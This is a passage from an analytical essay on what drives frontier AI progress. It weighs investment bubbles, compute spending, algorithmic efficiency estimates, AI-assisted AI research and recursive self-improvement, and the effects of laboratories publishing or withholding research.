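The result may not hold for frontier AI. Venture capitalists can often test a start-up's idea for a small sum and give up if it fails, whereas estimates of the cost of training GPT-4 range from $41 million to over $100 million. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf later found that venture capitalists had moved towards giving many start-ups a little money each. This favoured ideas that investors could test quickly and cheaply and reduced the share of innovation in complex technologies. Ordinary venture capital may therefore pay for many new uses of existing models but few new ways of training them. The large laboratories depend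 on a small number of very rich backers, and the sample contains few companies like them.

In *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (2022), Haddad, Ho and Loualiche found that the number of patents in a technology class was about 15 per cent higher during a bubble. They studied more than a million patents held by American companies. They counted an industry as in a bubble if its shares had at least doubled in two years, beaten the wider market by at least 100 percentage points over the same period, and gained more than 50 per cent over five years. This gave them 74 cases between 1962 and 2017, each covering one industry in one year.

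Share prices rose by much more than this. In the days after a company received a patent, investors normally raised its market value by an amount that matched the later benefit to its business. In a bubble, they valued a company's patents at 40 to 50 per cent more than at other times. Sales, profits and productivity over the next five years did not justify the difference.

An innovation by one company usually reduces its rivals' sales and share prices. In bubbles, the rivals' sales still suffered, but their share prices hardly moved. Haddad and colleagues explain that investors disagree about which company will win. Each company's shareholders are the people who believe in it most, so a competitor's success doesn't worry them.

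AI companies could benefit from the same disagreement. If some investors expect OpenAI to win and others expect Anthropic to, both companies can raise money, and together they may receive more than the whole industry can repay. That would increase spending on chips now, whichever investors turn out to be right. But the study covers listed companies, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed during most of the boom. The 15 per cent increase in patents is also only a correlation, and a technical advance could raise both patents and share prices. The authors accept that their definition may count some productive booms as bubbles.

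### Where the extra money goes

Much of the money that follows a popular product does not reach frontier research. Private funding for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, grew nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Total private investment in AI fell that year to $96 billion, so funding for all other AI must have dropped by more than $20 billion. Some investors in other AI may have switched to generative AI because of ChatGPT, and others may have left for unrelated reasons. Either way, the $25.2 billion overstates how much new money AI received from private investors.

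Application companies also receive much of this funding. A start-up that builds a legal assistant on somebody else's model helps frontier research mainly by paying for the model. One of Christiano's critics guessed that a dollar spent on applications speeds up progress towards general AI about a tenth as much as a dollar spent on pursuing it directly. He called the number a random guess, and no better estimate seems to exist.

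Rivalry also leads to duplicated work. If five laboratories each spend $1 billion on training similar models, they may advance the frontier much less than one laboratory that spends $5 billion. The duplication has some benefits because the laboratories try different methods and competition pushes each of them to move quickly. Still, a fivefold increase in spending may bring much less than a fivefold increase in progress.

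### The dispute over an AI bubble

In 2026 the companies that build data centres came to depend more on investors' confidence. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend up to $720 billion during the year, according to Veiga's *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* (2026). They first used their own cash, but Amazon sold $54 billion of bonds in March, and in June Alphabet announced that it was raising $80 billion by selling shares. In November the investment company Man Group estimated that the four companies' capital spending could exceed the cash from their operations in both 2026 and 2027, according to Sözcü's *Jensen Huang'ın dönüşü yetmedi*. The article also gives a forecast that the largest AI companies will raise about $250 billion from bonds this year.

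Investors were becoming less willing to pay. CBS News' *Tech stocks tumble as AI debt fears rattle Wall Street* (2026) reported that by mid-October they were selling shares in chip makers because of the debt used to fund AI construction. Seven of the largest technology companies together lost more than $4 trillion in market value in about six weeks, according to Daily Sabah's *'Huge repricing'*. By 25 November an index of chip companies had fallen more than 43 per cent from its June record.

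Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, during this decline. It raised $81.3 billion from 980 million shares (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The table compares the offer price with later prices. The company's latest published run rate was $81 billion throughout this period.

| Share price | Approximate value of Anthropic | Multiple of run rate | What 980 million shares would raise |
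|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price, $83 | $1.5 trillion | 18 | $81 billion |
| First trade, $111.50 | $2.0 trillion | 25 | $109 billion |
| First day's close, about $97 | $1.7 trillion | 21 | $95 billion |
| Low on 25 November, $73.85 | $1.3 trillion | 16 | $72 billion |

*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives the first day's close, and *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (CNA, 2026) gives the November low. The values and multiples are calculated from the $2 trillion valuation that news reports gave for the opening price. They show how much the money available for compute can vary within a week while sales stay the same.

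Anthropic keeps the money it raised, whatever happens to its share price. Some investors may have bought shares only because they feared missing a rare opportunity, as an analyst suggested in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). If so, Anthropic raised money for compute while they were still enthusiastic.

People who see a bubble point to the debt and to the companies' investments in one another. The European Central Bank warned that these "circular links" make the debt harder to assess. Adam Sarhan, who runs a financial website, told reporters that the bubble had already deflated and that the only question was how far prices would fall.

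Others think the technology justifies much of the investment. The Centre for Future Generations found inflated valuations and companies that exaggerated their use of AI, but it also found real technical progress and substantial revenue, which it considered a crucial difference from earlier technology bubbles. Anthropic's revenue has since strengthened that argument, because in the first nine months of 2026 it was about 13 times as high as in the same period of 2025. CNA attributes the fall in share prices partly to rising inflation, proposed tariffs and election results that pointed to more regulation, so the fall is not clear evidence against the argument.

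Both sides are mainly arguing about whether shareholders will get their money back. AI can advance quickly even if they lose money, because a company can still spend what it raises from overpriced shares on chips. A bubble would matter more for the pace of AI if it burst and laboratories could no longer raise money.

Investors expect OpenAI to be the next large listing. The $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking is about 25 times its revenue run rate, the same multiple at which Anthropic first traded. At Anthropic's multiple on 25 November, OpenAI would be worth about $800 billion. The comparison is rough, because the two companies count revenue differently and Anthropic has been growing faster. But at a lower valuation, OpenAI would have to sell a larger stake to pay for the same compute.

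Companies that rent out chips are also in difficulty. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 rose to almost 18 per cent in November. If new lenders charged the same rate, a $1 billion data centre financed entirely with debt would cost about $180 million a year in interest. Few customers pay enough rent to cover that, so CoreWeave would probably build less.

A crash would slow research gradually, because the chips already in place would keep running. Epoch AI notes that even with flat capital spending, the stock of compute could grow for years, chips would continue to improve and companies could still train new models. Deep cuts would slow research more, but mostly later, when the cancelled data centres would have opened. Laboratories with plenty of cash might gain for a while, since they could rent chips cheaply from developers that had run out of money.

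## How research raises capability

Investors can pay for chips, but what the chips can do depends on methods that researchers have to find. Money could hardly have replaced those methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer using the methods of 2012 would have needed about 3,360 times as much compute to match a typical notable language model of 2023. A training run that cost $1 million with the newer methods would have cost more than $3 billion with the older ones. An earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues, a 22,000-fold gain over the same period, would put the cost at $22 billion. Even with enthusiastic investors, no developer spent anything like that on a model in 2023.

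This is probably the best argument for research as the main driver, but the same argument can be made for compute. Developers increased the compute used for a training run roughly ten-million-fold over about the same period, and no known method could have made up for the lack of that increase. To compare research with compute, one has to know how fast methods improve and how much the improvement costs.

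### From better recipes to reasoning models

Some research shows developers how to get more from the chips they have. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws implying that developers should spend most extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more training text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this newer recipe, known as Chinchilla, made training 3.7 times as efficient at the scale of 2023. The two recipes perform about equally well at the small scale that Kaplan's team tested, so the older one wasted much compute only as training budgets grew. Nobody knows how many developers had followed the older recipe, so the real saving may have been smaller.

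Other research gives developers new ways to use compute. The most important recent example is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

A language model first learns to predict text during pretraining. To make a reasoning model, the developer then gives it many problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics or coding tasks with tests. The model tries each problem repeatedly, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Over time it learns to check its results and to try another approach when one fails. This training and RLHF both use reinforcement learning, but RLHF rewards answers that people like, while reasoning training mainly rewards correct ones.

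Before reasoning models, developers could use extra chips mainly to train larger models on more text. Now they can also use them to give a model more practice problems or to let the finished model think longer about each question. The research therefore gave companies another reason to buy chips.

OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a common scale. Every model that raised the top score after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The small reasoning model o1-mini scored 2.16. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released five months later, was far larger but had no reasoning training, and it scored slightly lower, at 2.09. The original GPT-4 had scored 1.60.

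These scores probably overstate how capable reasoning models are, because many of the tests cover mathematics and reasoning. Reasoning also moves part of the cost from training to use. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning is worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but each answer costs much more. If a developer saves $90 million on training but pays 5 cents more per answer, the saving is gone after 1.8 billion answers. A popular chatbot can reach that number quickly, so reasoning models need a lot of compute even when training is cheap.

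### How fast efficiency improves

The best-known estimate, from Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that efficiency improves about threefold a year. They analyzed more than 200 results published between 2012 and 2023 on two standard collections of text, and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The uncertainty range was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

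That study measured how well models predict text, so it leaves out most of what made reasoning models better. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a model's error in predicting text does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. But models learn to solve science problems and write code during that later stage.

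Ho, Denain and colleagues used test scores instead, and estimated a sixfold yearly gain. They assumed that a model's score depends on its training compute and the quality of its methods:

**score = k × log(compute) + b**

Here k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, so that differences in method would not affect the result. On average, k was 0.168. They then calculated that b rose by 0.297 a year for the leading models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives about 1.77, and raising e to that power gives a gain of about sixfold a year.

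The plausible range was wide, from 1-fold to 50-fold, mostly because k is uncertain. The calculation used three families of four models each. The first two gave central estimates of 5-fold and 4-fold, and the third gave 20-fold. If extra compute raises scores only a little, as it seemed to in the third family, better methods must explain more of the progress. The researchers were suspicious of the third family's result but found no good reason to exclude it.

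The top score rose by about 0.55 a year. On the same figures, better methods alone would have raised it by about 0.3 a year, a little over half of that. Because k is uncertain, better methods could account for anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, or 18 to 91 per cent of the rise.

Efficiency seems to improve faster still for developers who are catching up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, estimated in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the compute needed to match an existing level of performance fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year across models from 2023 to 2025. The estimate follows the models that reached each level with the least training compute and includes improvements made after pretraining.

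This figure may be too high because developers may tune later models to popular tests, and test questions can end up in the training text. Later models are also more likely to use reasoning, which requires more compute for each answer. A developer that trains a small model on a larger model's answers also relies partly on compute that somebody else paid for. Even if the figure is right, it describes how quickly others can match the leaders, who may be improving much more slowly.

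Estimates of how much better methods contributed also depend on the chosen level of performance. Better methods seem to have contributed little if early models could have reached that level with somewhat more compute, but seem to explain almost everything if it was far beyond those models. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that this choice could change an earlier estimate for image recognition about tenfold.

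Agreement between estimates can be misleading too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that imply halving times of 6 to 8 months: one from the 2024 study of text prediction, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one based on the falling price of using open models. They measure different things, so they do little to confirm one another. According to Epoch AI, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

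*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists two further estimates, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, for all stages of training combined. The table shows what each estimate implies if physical compute grows fourfold a year and the shares are measured in doublings.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute's share of growth |
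|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 65% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold | 56% |
| Lower estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues | All stages of training | 3.5-fold | 53% |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Test scores of leading models | About 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 44% (range 26 to 100%) |
| Higher estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues | All stages of training | 10-fold | 38% |
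| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | Does not apply |

Efficiency contributes more than compute only if it improves more than fourfold a year, and estimates fall on both sides of that rate. The higher estimates include newer models and later stages of training, which is some reason to think that methods contribute more now than they did before 2023. But the estimates are too uncertain to establish which factor is larger.

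### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues also broke their 3,360-fold gain down into individual advances. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer made training 352 times as efficient at 2023 scale. Chinchilla multiplied that by 3.7, and the other improvements they included multiplied it by only about 2.6. Measured in doublings, the transformer and Chinchilla account for 88 per cent of the gain.

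Chinchilla, like the transformer, helps much more when a developer has a lot of compute. With a very small compute budget, the total gain from better methods could be as low as 20-fold. Chips would have become about 32 times as efficient over ten years under Moore's law, the historical trend in computer hardware. A small developer may therefore have gained less from better methods than from better chips. The figures for 2023 are extrapolated from very small models, and a small error in the estimate of how the LSTM improves with scale would change them considerably.

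How much spending alone raises measured efficiency also depends on which older design is used for comparison. If a developer trains a series of models with the same modern design and increases the compute every year, the models' efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM, but not when measured against an ordinary transformer.

However, spending had this effect only because researchers had already invented the transformer. Google employees introduced it in 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT, when Google earned most of its money from advertising. Google needed profits to pay them, but it did not need a chatbot or investor excitement about chatbots.

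The scale of experiments also affects which methods researchers discover. A method that works well only in large models can look mediocre in a small experiment, so a team with few chips, such as a university group, may give up on it without learning that it works.

### What research costs

Laboratories use most of their development compute for experiments rather than finished models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only about 10 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 on the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. Researchers have found similar proportions at Chinese companies. Laboratories also spend heavily on staff. Salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models in one estimate, and the number of employees at leading laboratories has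 grown two- to threefold a year.

Research spending has to keep growing for efficiency to keep improving at the same rate, because easy discoveries come first. Cunningham and colleagues measure the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which combines staff and compute. They estimate that efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. In their model, if effort stopped growing, efficiency would still improve, but more and more slowly.

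Chips keep getting cheaper for the same performance, but few organisations could keep tripling their research effort without customers or very confident investors. This is the main weakness in the argument that research drives AI progress independently.

One commenter on the essay *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most new methods would never have appeared if compute had not become cheaper. The commenter thinks researchers would have run fewer experiments, and many would have spent their time on small manual adjustments with no lasting value. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what the same researchers would have done without cheaper chips.

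Some research is cheap. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, counted 82 improvements that together made training 33 times as fast, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The average improvement was about 4 per cent. METR estimated that each 1 per cent speed-up took about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. At that rate, the whole gain took about 5,600 hours, or roughly $840,000 of labour at $150 an hour.

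METR considers its estimate very uncertain, and the early improvements were probably easier. Still, a group of enthusiasts made a lot of progress without a product to sell. But it would cost them more to test whether their improvements also work in models thousands of times larger.

### AI systems that do AI research

Laboratories now also use AI to do part of the research, which could reduce their dependence on human staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of this work Claude does. The index uses a six-step scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to AI that finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without a human.

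Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of the work Anthropic measured is fully autonomous. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

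Anthropic based the index on internal messages and documents, and its own models made the ratings. The index could also rise sharply while research speeds up only a little. For example, a company may ask Claude to run many experiments that its researchers would previously have skipped as not worth the time.

OpenAI's spending shows a similar change. Willison (2026) describes a company chart of how much AI its median researcher uses. The cost was close to zero in February, about $150 a day in June and about $600 a day by late August. At $600 a day, a year of 250 working days would cost $150,000 per researcher. Willison guesses that a jump in late July came when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

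Other steps limit how much AI coding speeds up research. Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If coding takes 40 per cent of a project's time and AI does it eight times as fast, the project still takes 65 per cent of the original time, which makes it only about 1.5 times as fast. Human review of Claude's code became the new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

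AI systems may also make only the easier discoveries. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking apples, and note that several experts think AI has so far taken only the low-hanging fruit. When METR let six AI models work on the NanoGPT contest with up to $10,000 to spend, the models contributed little. They started from the March 2026 record, which people had already improved 33-fold. Newer models may do better.

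### Is AI research already accelerating?

In September, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress, which is the threshold set in its safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets the threshold if capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI, rather than more compute, is a plausible cause. In its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

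In a later study, METR examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic had made as much progress on tests in one year as in the previous two. The speed-up was plausibly between about 1.3-fold and 3-fold, and METR thought AI probably caused most of it, Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, believes Anthropic has already crossed its threshold.

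Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's researchers disagreed about some of them. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that AI is speeding up the company's research but it is hard to know by how much. He defended the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

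The result may also apply only to tasks that a computer can grade. Real research includes vague problems, and progress on those could be slower. Anthropic may have underestimated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger.

METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason for the acceleration. But Anthropic also uses compute for experiments and for running Claude as a researcher. Its total spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in the year to June 2026. So even if Claude was responsible for most of the acceleration, it was working with a rapidly growing budget.

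### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Better AI can speed up research, which produces still better AI. People often call this recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about how strong the effect must be for the term to apply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask, more precisely, whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or compute.

Their answer depends on three quantities multiplied together:

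**return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1**

The return to research is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimate the last quantity at 6.5 on that scale. The middle quantity must then be greater than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index has to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

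Their rough estimate, based on how much engineers say AI helps them, is 9 per cent, which makes the product about 0.6. A 10 per cent improvement in efficiency would then lead to a further 6 per cent, then 3.6 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 25 per cent. If the product were above 1, each round would be larger than the last.

All of these numbers are uncertain. If efficiency improves sixfold a year instead of threefold and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent, which matches the estimate. But higher estimates of efficiency growth usually rest on the assumption that compute has a weaker effect on scores, which would raise the threshold again. The estimate of 9 per cent is also an average for the period since coding agents came out, and the study finds that the effect has been growing.

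METR's twofold speed-up is consistent with the calculation, because AI can make research twice as fast and still leave the product below 1. Progress would then slow again unless laboratories kept adding compute and staff. In a separate note for METR (2026), two of the study's authors write that a shortage of data, compute or experiments could stop an acceleration, but that they cannot rule out a long and rapid one. Cotra is more worried. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, simply extending the trend leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

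### Customers or compute

AI systems can do research without customers. In the formula above, better AI improves methods directly, and there is no term for sales. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI becomes much better at improving algorithms but hardly any better at work that customers would pay for. AI research would then speed up without a comparable effect on the economy.

Laboratories also use their best models before they release them. If Willison is right about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's researchers were relying heavily on the model more than a month before customers could use it. Mowshowitz says that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when its unreleased models are included. A model can therefore speed up research even while it is withheld from the public.

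AI systems that do research need compute both to run and to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. That share started from a very low level, but those chips could otherwise have run experiments or served customers.

The money for the chips can come from customers, investors, the profits of an older business or a government. Anthropic's came from investors in early 2025, but by 2026 the company's sales were large enough to cover its research compute. Its 30,000 agents therefore depended partly on its commercial success, even though they could do their work without customers.

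The importance of that success depends on whether the feedback can sustain itself. If the three quantities multiply to less than 1, laboratories have to keep buying more compute to maintain their pace, and sales help pay for it. If they multiply to more than 1, a laboratory could keep accelerating for some time with the chips it already has, even if its customers left.

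## What publishing research adds

Publishing a method speeds up progress only if other developers get it sooner than they would have by finding it themselves, hiring somebody who knew it or working it out from a product. A simple formula separates the quantities involved:

**effect of publishing = time saved × number of developers helped × importance of the idea**

The time saved is how much sooner other developers can use the idea, and the idea's importance is its monthly value to one of them. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to cut training costs by 20 per cent, and five rivals each spend $100 million a month on training. Each rival would save $20 million a month. If the rivals would otherwise have needed six months to find the method, publishing it saves them 6 × 5 × $20 million, or $600 million. If departing employees would have spread it within a month anyway, publishing saves them $100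 million. The laboratory saves money on its own training whether or not it publishes.

The formula treats all developers alike, although helping a leading laboratory advances the frontier, while helping one that is a year behind mostly adds competition. It also leaves out later discoveries, which can come sooner if developers learn a method early and start improving it. This matters most for ideas that a whole field builds on.

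### How soon others would have had the idea

The transformer is the best example of such an idea. Google employees published it in 2017, and other companies built their language models on it, including OpenAI with its GPT models. Its efficiency gains were so large that getting it even a year sooner would have mattered a great deal to the rest of the field.

Nobody knows how much time "Attention Is All You Need" saved. The transformer's advantage was much smaller with the training compute used in 2017 than with today's, so other teams had less reason to look for something like it, but they also would have lost less without it. Google would probably have struggled to keep it secret for long, because researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Noam Shazeer, one of the paper's authors, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving Google for OpenAI, according to Tech Brew.

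Chain-of-thought prompting was much easier to discover. The user asks a model to write out its intermediate steps before answering, which helps with problems that take several steps. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano recalls that people discovered this independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020. OpenAI's staff had discussed it before they trained GPT-3. If he is right, a paper announcing the idea would have saved almost no time.

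But Christiano also says that the method did not spread at first, because few people had access to GPT-3 and the results were not yet very good. In 2022, a Google team published the best-known tests of the method, which showed that it worked well in large models. Publication may therefore have saved some time by showing developers which of many familiar tricks deserved their attention.

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, provides a rare measure of how much outsiders can do without a paper. DeepMind demonstrated the system and described its general design, but did not publish the details for more than half a year. In about seven months, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which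 takes the numbers from a chart. Both teams published on the same day, so DeepMind's paper could save other researchers only the work of closing the remaining gap in accuracy.

The academics benefited from knowing that the problem could be solved. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed once somebody had done it. A product can have the same effect without a paper, because a rival who sees it working knows the research is worth paying for.

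### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 in September 2024 but kept its training method secret. Several other laboratories built reasoning models within months. Anthropic may have needed only about two weeks, but Epoch AI heard that figure by word of mouth.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1. The company published a paper on the method, offered a free app and released the model's weights, the trained numbers that anyone can download to run the model. Martens (2025) explains in *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* that R1 made public what OpenAI had been doing in secret. OpenAI had therefore kept the general recipe secret for about four months.

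Other developers quickly applied similar methods at even lower cost. In February an academic team used only 1,000 worked examples to teach an existing model to reason, and the start-up Prime Intellect produced such examples from many models. These projects were cheap partly because others had already paid to train the models they started from.

Releasing R1's weights spread its abilities separately from the paper. Developers can distil a larger model by training a smaller one on its answers, without understanding how the larger one was trained. DeepSeek did this itself with 800,000 examples. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, scored 72.6 per cent on a difficult mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8 per cent. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 per cent, so distillation did not transfer all of R1's ability to a very small model.

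Investors reacted to R1 by selling AI shares, which lost about $1 trillion in value. Many concluded that developers would need fewer expensive chips, a conclusion Martens considers premature. He cites Amodei's estimate that DeepSeek had achieved a net efficiency gain of about fourfold, in line with the existing trend. AI developers had already noticed V3, the model underlying R1, in December, but the market fell only after R1 and its app had attracted much wider attention. This suggests that investors were responding more to the publicity than to the technical information, although R1 was also a better model than V3.

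The market's fall did not lead the largest companies to cut their spending. In late February, Microsoft repeated its plan to invest $80 billion in AI. Meta's increase to $65 billion is weaker evidence, because the company announced it just before the fall. The largest companies' plans for 2026 were far higher. Martens had expected investment to keep growing, partly for the reason Friar gives, that cheaper AI leads to more use. DeepSeek's paper may have contributed to that growth, but the companies were already expanding before it appeared.

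R1 itself probably earned little. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but it fits the view that R1 mattered more as a source of methods and a threat to competitors than as a product. R1 also encouraged other Chinese companies to release their weights. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek as one reason for opening its ERNIE 4.5 model.

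### Why laboratories publish less

American laboratories had been moving the other way since ChatGPT. Google had published several hundred AI studies since 2019, but in early 2023 it told researchers to publish their findings only after the company had a chance to use them in products. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* attributes this to a Washington Post report, which relied on people familiar with the meeting where Google announced the change. Google was worried that its papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. It also began turning research into products faster.

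Google DeepMind later restricted publication further, according to a Financial Times report based on interviews with seven current and former researchers. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) excerpts the report at length. The company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. DeepMind was most reluctant to release ideas that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look worse than others. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today.

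Google tightened its rules for publishing research after the success of ChatGPT, a competitor's product. The resulting slower spread of ideas may have offset some of the acceleration from ChatGPT. A six-month embargo delays other developers by at most six months per paper, and by less if they find the idea themselves. But the reports do not show how many papers Google delayed or abandoned, so the size of this effect is unknown.

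Small companies may lose the most when laboratories publish less, because they often cannot afford to repeat the missing research or hire somebody who did it, as a large laboratory can. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the head of the start-up Iris.ai warned that DeepMind's restrictions on publishing would stifle innovation.

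AI companies also gave safety reasons for secrecy. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, said in 2023 that the company had been "wrong" to share its research so openly, because AI would eventually become too powerful for that. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company generally did not publish capability research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. Anthropic was also cautious about demonstrating new capabilities, and held back an early version of Claude. Both companies also had a commercial interest in keeping their methods from competitors, so their stated reasons are not enough to establish why they withheld their work.

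Anthropic's defence of its redactions in METR's October 2026 assessment is consistent with the 2023 policy. But one decision about internal data does not show how strictly the company still applies that policy to research papers.

### What secrecy buys

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index from January to May 2026. That lag is a rough estimate of how long secrecy can protect a lead.

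To calculate the average lag, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. If the open model has to score higher outright, the average lag grows to six months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for some skills. Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match three important closed ones.

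| Comparison | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| The same period, stricter comparison | 6 months |
| Visual and spatial reasoning, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Matching OpenAI's o1 | 8.5 months |
| Matching Anthropic's Opus 4.5 | 4.8 months |
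| Matching OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each generation of models. Their figures fit this only roughly, since six months is about 70 per cent of 8.5, not half. They also chose a different set of tests for each generation, so the times are not strictly comparable.

Some of the lag would remain even if closed laboratories published everything, because open developers usually have fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A developer also needs time to train a new model after learning a method. If training takes three months, secrecy may account for only one month of a four-month lag.

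Secrecy can also protect a method for longer than the lag, which is measured from the release of the model trained with it. A laboratory may have used the method for months by then. After OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it waited 218 days to release it. A rival that caught up four months after the release would have done so about 11 months after training ended.

Public test scores can make open models look closer to closed models than they are. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. Developers can also copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, which is called distillation, even if its training method is secret. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of doing this with Claude, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from it. So a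 company that keeps its papers secret but sells access to its model still helps its rivals.

The pace of the frontier depends more on how quickly the leading laboratories learn from one another. They have plenty of chips, follow the academic literature and hire each other's researchers. If Anthropic really did reproduce o1's method in two weeks, a paper from OpenAI would have saved it little time. Publication today probably helps smaller developers more than it helps the leading laboratories, except when an idea is as hard to find as the transformer may have been.

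### Should safety researchers withhold their findings?

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable. Some people who worry about the speed of AI therefore want safety researchers to publish less. Others reply that there are too few safety researchers for publishing less to slow AI much.

Suppose ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety, and both groups are equally able. If all the safety researchers switched to capability research, they would increase its workforce by 10 per cent and probably speed it up by less than that. Their safety papers should speed it up even less, since they are aimed at something else. If the safety researchers stopped publishing and their field slowed down by half, safety would lose far more than it gained from slower capability research. The numbers are illustrative, but the conclusion holds over a wide range of them.

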